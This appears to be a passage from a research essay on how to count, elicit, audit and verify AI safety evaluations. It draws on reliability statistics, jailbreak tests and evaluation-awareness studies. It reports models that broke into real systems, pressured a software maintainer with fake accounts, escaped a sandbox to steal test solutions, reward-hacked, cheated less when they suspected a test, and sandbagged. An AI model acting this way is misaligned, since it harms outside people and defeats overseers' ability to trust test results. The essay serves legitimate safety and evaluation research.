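The full template also calls for a detectable effect size, fixed in advance, and results on kinds of attack that the developer held back. If a harm may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

Most of this would take a developer little effort, since it already has the counts. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the results were correlated. The newest of the nine dates from May 2025, so later system cards may include more of this information.

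The 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 shows why it matters whether failures are counted by prompt or by answer. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can do so. But Anthropic collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers, which could be anywhere from 4 to 20. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users because answers are what they receive.

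### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to control aircraft. A common requirement for critical systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But they argued that nobody could show by testing that complex software met the requirement.

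In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

Fixing faults during testing does not save enough time, because testers find the common faults first and take ever longer to find the rest. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had dropped as testers removed six bugs. The program would have reached the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

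Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion. Someone who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it the same chance of running for a billion hours, they would need to have seen it run for a billion hours without failing, or have had strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

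A developer's track record provides only limited confidence. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers must gather new evidence after each change. A developer that patches its model two days before release has only two days of clean testing on the version it releases.

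The argument does not fully apply to language models. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing can work for a system that receives inputs rarely and processes them quickly. A system that gets one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. Developers can also test thousands of copies of a language model at once. But the public sends popular models billions of requests a day, and a person or a program has to judge every test answer. For most harms, a developer does not need to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion. The argument matters most for harms so severe that a single failure would be a disaster.

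Engineers have mostly responded by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for British nuclear plants under which a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants needed separate safety mechanisms to provide any further reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

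### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

One reply to this argument is that a test can show more than whether a model passed or failed. A language model's answers vary, so a model that refuses a request has some chance of complying if asked again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates that chance for each test prompt, then uses the riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompts in a larger set would be.

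An invented example shows the pattern the method relies on. Suppose one prompt in 10 has at least a 1-in-100-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, and one in 100 has at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Going from one prompt in 10 to one in 100 halves the number of zeros in the odds, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-100 chance, and one in 10,000 has at least a 1-in-10 chance. A developer who tested 100 prompts and saw only refusals could then predict a serious risk of harmful answers across 10,000 prompts. The method plots the ten highest scores on a scale where this pattern forms a straight line, fits a line to them, and extends it.

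Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record floods and heatwaves, gives some reason to expect such a line. Across all the misuse experiments, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, somewhat less often than in the 900-prompt case mentioned earlier. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was about a factor of 50, so some misses were large.

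Another reason for caution is that most of the misuse forecasts estimated the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute, although a model could give the same help in many other words. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, while going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion requires a factor of a million.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of any harmful answer rather than of one fixed sentence. They first showed how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

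Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier tried the method on very small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The tester alters the model to make harmful answers common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a certain answer has a 1-in-10 chance from the altered model and a 1-in-10,000 chance from the real one. The answer is 1,000 times less likely from the real model, so the tester counts each appearance as one-thousandth of a failure. If it appears 50 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate.

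They also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to another.

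The method requires access to the model's weights, and the altered model must fail in the same ways as the real one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse when the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that matters in the real one. An objection to a related method, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, gives an example. If the altered model says "numbskull" more often but "buffoon" no more often than before, a tester who extrapolates from it can badly underestimate how often the real model insults people. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the real model and spend more of the budget on partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

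Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) challenge the original forecasts most directly in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took real user prompts labeled "toxic" and measured the chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

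One explanation is that real use includes rare kinds of prompt that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while 10 billion real requests will contain about 100. Extending a line through the results for ordinary prompts will not predict these failures if the model responds to the rare prompts differently. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the models so that their worst failures would follow the line more closely. This cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to protect a password, but only about threefold in their main example with toxic prompts.

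### From test prompts to real users

The rule of three and the forecasts both assume that the test prompts come from the same population as the real ones. Without some link between the two populations, a clean result puts no limit on how often the model fails in use. Kaur proves this by considering a model that fails only on a kind of request that almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all of real use. This model will produce a clean test result and then fail on nearly every real request.

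In a less extreme case, suppose the 600 invented prompts represent 98% of what users ask, and the model never fails on those requests. The other 2% are in a language the test left out, and the model fails on a tenth of them. Out of 10 million requests, 200,000 would be in that language and the model would fail on 20,000, even though the clean result was accurate for the requests the prompts represented.

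If the developer knows that 98% of requests are of the tested kind, it can still calculate a limit. The failure rate for those requests is at most 0.5%. Even if the model fails on every request of the untested kind, the overall failure rate is at most 0.98 × 0.5% + 2%, or about 2.5%. This guarantee is weak but valid. Testing the missing language would improve it more than running more prompts of the kind already tested.

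Public benchmarks are a poor match for everyday use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This mismatch may not matter for deliberate misuse, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most of the real queries came from ordinary users. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, and Kaur thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks.

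A developer can make tests more like real use by drawing prompts from earlier conversations or a small trial release. But people change what they ask as models improve, and a new product may attract different users. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability result from one site into a result for the other.

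A limit on the average failure rate describes requests drawn at random. Attackers deliberately look for the request most likely to work and repeat it, so the limit doesn't apply to them. Even a request that succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and the attacker can then share the answer with anyone.

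## Checking that the tests reached the model's full abilities

Suppose an agent in the invented campaign fails at a hacking task 600 times in a row. If the testers forgot to install a tool it needed, or cut off every attempt after ten minutes, the failures reflect the test setup more than the model's ability. The log would still show 600 completed tests. Anyone judging the campaign therefore has to check the elicitation, which is the testers' effort to draw out the model's strongest performance or worst behaviour.

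METR (2024) gave three reasons for testing a model with some enhancement rather than as supplied. Someone who steals a model, or downloads an openly released one, can retrain it. Even without retraining, it is hard to predict the most that many users might achieve with clever prompts and tools. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model specifically to fail the evaluator's tasks.

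OpenAI argues in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that the right setup depends on what the testers want to claim. To claim that a model cannot do something, they should give it the best tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To claim that safeguards hold, they need to test those safeguards against the strongest credible attack that fits the threat model. To claim that one model outperforms another, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both.

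### The version tested and its safeguards

While testing GPT-5.5, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its outside red teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute was unable to test that final version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Its finding therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards. The released ones may well be sound, but the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

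A bad result on an early version may not apply to the release either. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists the models Apollo has tested for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Apollo had near-final checkpoints of several OpenAI models, but only an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. That snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, but Anthropic could still change the model after the test.

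Testers who want to measure a dangerous ability usually need the safeguards off, because a refusal looks like an inability to do the task. OpenAI (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Training also affects results, so readers need to know which version of a model was tested. When Apollo tested GPT-5's reasoning model for deception, the release version took deceptive actions in about 4% of attempts, compared with 28% for a version trained to answer any request.

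The number of failures can also depend on what counts as a failure and which protections are included in the system. Before GPT-5's release, 19 contractors with PhDs in biology reported 46 possible jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. Only three contained specific information that would be useful for developing biological weapons, and OpenAI judged that a monitor on the model's output would have blocked all three.

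### Harness, tools and budget

A harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model carries out a task. On long tasks, the record of the model's work can become longer than the text it can handle at once. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated computer networks when its harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant information as the record grows. A tester who left out compaction would have underestimated the model.

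Attackers can build harnesses too. UK AISI's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write one for their GPT-5.5 jailbreak. The harness inserted the attack pattern into the conversation and kept it there across turns, so the jailbreak worked on long tasks as well as single questions. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, since users are likely to have it, though a specialised harness may do better.

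Using the same harness for every model makes comparisons fairer but may understate what some models can do. METR uses a small set of standard harnesses to estimate time horizons. When it changed its tasks and testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup so that a change in the test would not look like a change in the models.

A model can also score below its ability because its attempts are too short. In one test on a simulated network, the smaller of two GPT-5 reasoning models succeeded twice without hints, while the larger one never did. OpenAI thinks this was probably because the larger model typically made shorter attempts. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence that it lacked the skill.

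The number of attempts matters as well. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, failed the same task in all 16 tries before its release, but later succeeded in 1 of 30. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, there was a 58% chance that all 16 tries would fail, so the earlier result was weak evidence that it couldn't do the task.

Each attempt also needs a large enough budget. In a UK AISI cyber evaluation, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound, because it shows only what the model achieved with that harness and budget.

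A testing budget should also match what the attackers in the threat model could spend. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50. A successful attack then costs $2,500 on average, which a criminal gang could easily afford. If each attempt cost $50,000, the average would be $2.5 million, and the same success rate would matter mainly for governments and other rich attackers.

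### Time to test and access to the reasoning

Evaluators need time to write tests suited to the model, find out why a run failed and repeat it. METR said its tests of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 were short and used simple harnesses. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 that summer. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of those days. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy group IAPS, says outside evaluators lack the time and access to test rigorously.

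Total hours worked don't show how long testers had access to the model. Ten people who each work ten hours on the only day of access put in 100 hours, but if they discover that evening that a tool was broken, they have no time to rerun the tests. The dates of access are therefore as useful to a reader as the hours worked.

Evaluators also need transcripts, and preferably the reasoning that many models write before they answer, because a score can be too high as well as too low. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers of the runs found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

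A model may also score well because it saw the answers in training. To check for this with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench using flaws from the previous three months. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the new version.

There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes tasks that a model could realistically solve only by using a clue. When the model had to reason through the clue, its written reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. Reading the reasoning should therefore work better for catching complicated plans than simple habits, which a model can follow without writing about them.

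### Whether the test environment was closed

Testers can be wrong about where their test environment ends. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that a configuration mistake had connected some of its cybersecurity tests to the internet. The models, which had been told they were in a simulation, broke into real systems.

Internet access during testing can cause problems even when testers allow it deliberately. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project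 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, but no longer is.

An escape can also make a test's results invalid. During a test called ExploitGym, an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated environment, hacked into Hugging Face (a site that hosts AI models and data), and tried to steal the test's solutions. A high score from stolen solutions would not measure the skill being tested. Testers can reduce these risks by trying to reach an outside server from inside the environment before the test, and by checking the network records afterwards.

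### The assurances METR asked for

METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows what an outsider can do about conditions it cannot observe. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to strategically mislead them or sabotage their work, or to be capable of copying itself and surviving outside human control. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, in line with the trend. It also identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed, and was confident that these failures were due to the model rather than faults in the tests.

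These results would be misleading if OpenAI had trained the model in a way that led it to conceal its abilities. METR therefore set out its main assumptions and asked OpenAI about them. OpenAI published a summary with examples of its answers, shortened further here:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
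| The model's ability to underperform on purpose or sabotage research was not a large jump over earlier models | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

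METR said this information gave it much more confidence than in its previous pre-release evaluations. The assertion about elicitation is especially useful to an evaluator with only three weeks, because the developer's staff have had longer to find out which methods work.

Still, these are OpenAI's statements about its own work, and several cover only what it knew. A developer that never looked for a better harness could truthfully report that it knew of none. But specific written answers are better than a general promise to cooperate, because later evidence could prove a specific answer false. The contractors in the invented campaign could ask for similar answers about which checkpoint they had, which safeguards were on, and whether the developer's staff had obtained higher scores on the same tasks.

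### Models that recognise a test

METR also considered whether GPT-5 might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. An automated monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it. But people who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes identified the situation as a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of evaluation. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, though in others it guessed wrong. METR acknowledged that its checks would not have stopped a sufficiently capable model from undermining the evaluation, but thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to be that capable.

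Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, but a clean test result is much less reassuring if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test.

In the earlier example, a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If a reader starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the model is unsafe, a clean result lowers that chance to 10%. But if an unsafe model had a 50% chance of recognising the campaign, and behaved perfectly when it did, the campaign would break it only 45% of the time, and a clean result would lower the reader's estimate only to 38%. Sending more prompts of the same kind would not help much, because the model could recognise those too.

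Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The rate was 0% in the comparison samples.

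UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. But rates have not risen steadily. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that Apollo found awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The tests and definitions differ, so these figures don't reliably show which model is most aware. A lower rate may also mean only that a model wrote about its suspicions less often.

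A model that considers it might be in a test does not necessarily behave differently. The effect on behaviour is harder to measure, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports some of the clearest figures, from a small experiment. Models were given a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that looks like a benchmark could miss most of Fable 5.2's cheating.

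Apollo Research faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 41% to 51% of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in an evaluation. Given that awareness and the three-day limit, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI expanded its caveats, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

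### How evaluators respond

The simplest response is to read the model's reasoning, without which Apollo would have seen only GPT-5.5's reassuring answers. But this works only if the model writes its reasoning in words people can follow. IAPS warns that competition may push developers towards designs that abandon readable reasoning, and wants minimum standards to prevent this. A model may also tailor its reasoning to the people reading it. When Apollo asked Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, the model's reasoning included "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

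Evaluators can also change how much the model suspects it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that harmful covert behaviour became more common when awareness of a test was removed from models' reasoning, and less common when it was inserted. The difference gives evaluators some idea of how much a normal test overstates how well the model behaves. But editing a model's reasoning is artificial, so the model may behave differently in ordinary use.

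A model sometimes suspects it is being tested without this appearing in its written reasoning, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scored how much awareness of being tested had affected the model's behavior. The score linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have this kind of deeper access too.

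Retraining can help reveal hidden abilities, as it did in the sandbagging exercise described earlier. METR expects to need stronger methods of this kind as models approach dangerous levels of ability. Retraining is less useful for finding out how a model tends to behave, because training it to misbehave would change what the evaluator wants to measure.

Conversations that resemble ordinary use contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. In a representative set of such conversations, OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model, compared with 4.8% for o3. These conversations are useful for finding common faults, but they rarely give a model the chance to do something like sabotage its developer's research.

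Evaluation awareness undermines evidence of good behaviour much more than evidence of bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated UK AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think nothing was real.

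### Whether testing the final version comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because some of the most severe risks may arise when the developer's own staff start using the model, often long before the public can. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to warnings, and testing the model alone cannot reveal either. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, further weakens late tests. Apollo adds that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

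METR had made a similar point about GPT-5. It said that if it had found significant risks, the best time to act on them would have passed before it received access, because internal use and theft of the model also posed risks.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a further reason to examine earlier checkpoints. A scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and people cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do. A model may acquire these traits gradually. An earlier checkpoint might therefore openly show a tendency that further training hides, and evaluators who saw only the final version would miss it.

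Apollo also wants outsiders to review training data and the developer's responses to warning signs. A developer that notices alarming reasoning might train the model on examples of less alarming reasoning. Each such fix may be sensible, but after enough of them the model may have learned only to write reasoning that looks harmless.

Apollo considers it likely that scheming is much easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also notes that nobody has yet seen scheming models emerge in the wild, so evaluators do not know exactly what to test for. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the argument. Even if scheming is no easier to detect during training, evaluators can examine earlier checkpoints while training continues, whereas tests of the final version can delay a release.

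OpenAI has started testing models earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of the model. It has also agreed to let six Apollo evaluators work inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Earlier testing does not replace tests of the version that people will use. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make. One is that strong evaluations and red teaming suggest the model has no tendency to subvert its developers. The other three concern training, internal use and whether anyone would notice subversive reasoning.

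The case for late testing is stronger for misuse by the public, because the protections that matter are the ones in place at release. Late changes can also introduce faults. The sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes, and a checkpoint that lacked some of them might have passed. The AI Security Institute has suggested testing again even after release when the system changes significantly, for example when it gains web search or can handle longer documents.

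A short test of the final version can be worthwhile. UK AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's earlier cyber safeguards in six hours, so one more day with the final safeguards could have shown whether the same attack still worked.

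## Checking from outside that the planned tests were run

Most of what the public knows about a test campaign comes from the developer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that its system cards include outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI. To verify that the planned tests were run, an outsider has to compare a plan written before testing began with a complete log of the tests. The outsider should then rerun a random sample of the tests, interview the staff, and trace each finding to its fix. Each step reveals only some omissions.

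### A plan fixed before testing

If the developer in the invented campaign wrote its plan after the testing ended, it could leave out the six combinations that nobody ran and report 114 out of 114. Finalizing the plan before testing starts prevents this. The plan should also state the checkpoint, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, because a developer that can change these after seeing the results can turn failures into passes.

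Developers have good reason not to publish such a plan, because attackers could use it to work out what nobody will test. They can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the plan's text. Changing one word produces a different string, so an auditor who receives the plan months later can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has altered it.

A dishonest developer could still publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal the one that best fits the results. It could also try the riskiest tests privately and leave the worst of them out of the plan. Giving a single plan to an auditor before the testers start prevents the first but not the second. The plan's date also doesn't show that it was thorough, since a developer can carry out every test in a plan that covers too little.

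Plans sometimes have to change. A tester who discovers a new kind of attack on the third day should pursue it, and the developer can add it to the plan with a date and a reason.

When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had lacked clear rules for recording changes to some placeholder evaluations. It also thought standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, might have raised some scores slightly. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anyone with the schedule and the log could have spotted the late tests, but spotting the weak elicitation would have required knowing how to get more out of the model. The public learned of both because Anthropic chose to report them.

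Outsiders can seldom compare a test plan with the results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for reporting evaluations, based on a review of 52 papers, that includes commitments made before a test begins. The public database built on that framework omits these commitments because they are rarely recorded in published sources and evaluators would have had to enter them by hand.

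### Logs that include every run

A log is complete if it records every attempt, including those that crashed, found nothing or gave an awkward result. Kaur's reporting template for clean results depends on counts that only a complete log can supply. Auditors can make a log hard to alter by requiring each entry to include a hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. But this does not reveal tests that nobody logged.

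To find those, an auditor needs a second count from a different system, such as the servers that run the model or the bill for computing time. Suppose the testers' log in the invented campaign contains 61,200 requests, while the servers recorded 64,000 from the testers' accounts. The developer then has to explain the other 2,800, which may come from a faulty script or from a day of testing that somebody deleted from the log. The second count has to be separate, because two logs subject to the same interruptions tend to miss the same actions, as Theodoro found with AI agents. Even then, a developer could run unwelcome tests through an account that the auditor doesn't know about.

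A developer may not know what its own records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for tests in which its models had reached the internet by mistake. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins to real systems. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic noticed the gap in August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

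Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This search was far more thorough than the first, but it relied on an Anthropic model to recognise misconduct by Anthropic models. Preparing records for an outsider had exposed a gap before the outsider read any of them. If Anthropic had kept a list of every test environment and its internet settings from the start, much of the search would have been unnecessary.

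Published records are much less detailed than these. Reuel and colleagues' database covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacks at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the form of the prompt or the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outside group both reported on the same thing, the outside groups provided 16.6% of these details and the developers provided none.

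These figures cover only what organisations published, and a developer may have excellent logs that it has not published. Most of the results are also benchmark scores, which are easier to document than a contractor's week of improvised attacks.

### Comparing the plan with the log

The developer in the invented campaign reports that testers ran 114 of 120 combinations. An auditor who compares the plan with the log line by line might find this:

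| What the log shows (invented) | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Run as planned | 103 |
| Run on an earlier checkpoint | 6 |
| Run without a tool that the plan required | 3 |
| Run twice, with only the second result in the summary | 2 |
| Not run | 6 |
| Total | 120 |

Testers ran 103 combinations as planned, so execution is 86% instead of 95%. The developer told no lies, because testers did try all 114.

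Testers may have repeated the two tests because the first attempts crashed, which would be reasonable, or because the first results looked bad. If a model fails a test 30% of the time, and the developer repeats every failed run once and reports only the repeat, the reported failure rate drops to 9%. The auditor should therefore also look for runs in the log that are not in the plan.

Comparing settings can expose lapses that a count of tests would miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Most of the 133 million conversations probably had nothing to do with weapons. Still, regularly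 comparing the safeguards that were on with those that should have been could have exposed the eleven-month gap sooner.

The log will still match the plan even if a tester barely tried, so an auditor has to read some of the transcripts to find out how much work each entry represents.

### Rerunning a sample and talking to staff

An auditor can rerun some of the tests to check whether the log reports their results correctly. The auditor should choose the sample, and only after receiving the log, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could take special care over those tests. Suppose the auditor reruns 20 of the 114 tests, chosen at random. If the developer misreported ten of the 114, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer misreported only one, the chance is 18%, and the auditor would have to rerun 109 tests to raise it to 95%. A random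 sample of 20 would therefore probably catch widespread misreporting but miss a single misreported result, so the auditor should also rerun the few tests on which the safety claim most depends.

A rerun may give a different result even if everyone was honest, because a model's answers vary. Suppose the log shows no failures in 50 attempts and a rerun of 50 produces three. If nothing about the test has changed, three failures among 100 attempts would all fall in the second 50 about 12% of the time, so the auditor should ask for more attempts before accusing anyone. A matching rerun isn't conclusive either, because it will reproduce any mistake in the original setup. A rerun also requires the developer to have kept the exact checkpoint and harness.

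Few published test results have been independently repeated. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings could account for much of this, but readers can't tell without a record of those settings.

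Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. Staff may remember a test that they proposed and a manager cut, or an alarming early result that led the team to rewrite the plan. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, an outsourced tester described a boss hinting that the team should let the defenders win, which no log would record. A developer can limit what interviews reveal by choosing who takes part or sending a manager to sit in. The auditor should therefore choose people from a full staff list and include contractors, who may have left before the interviews start.

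### What METR could see at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that conclusion for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not compare a test plan with a log.

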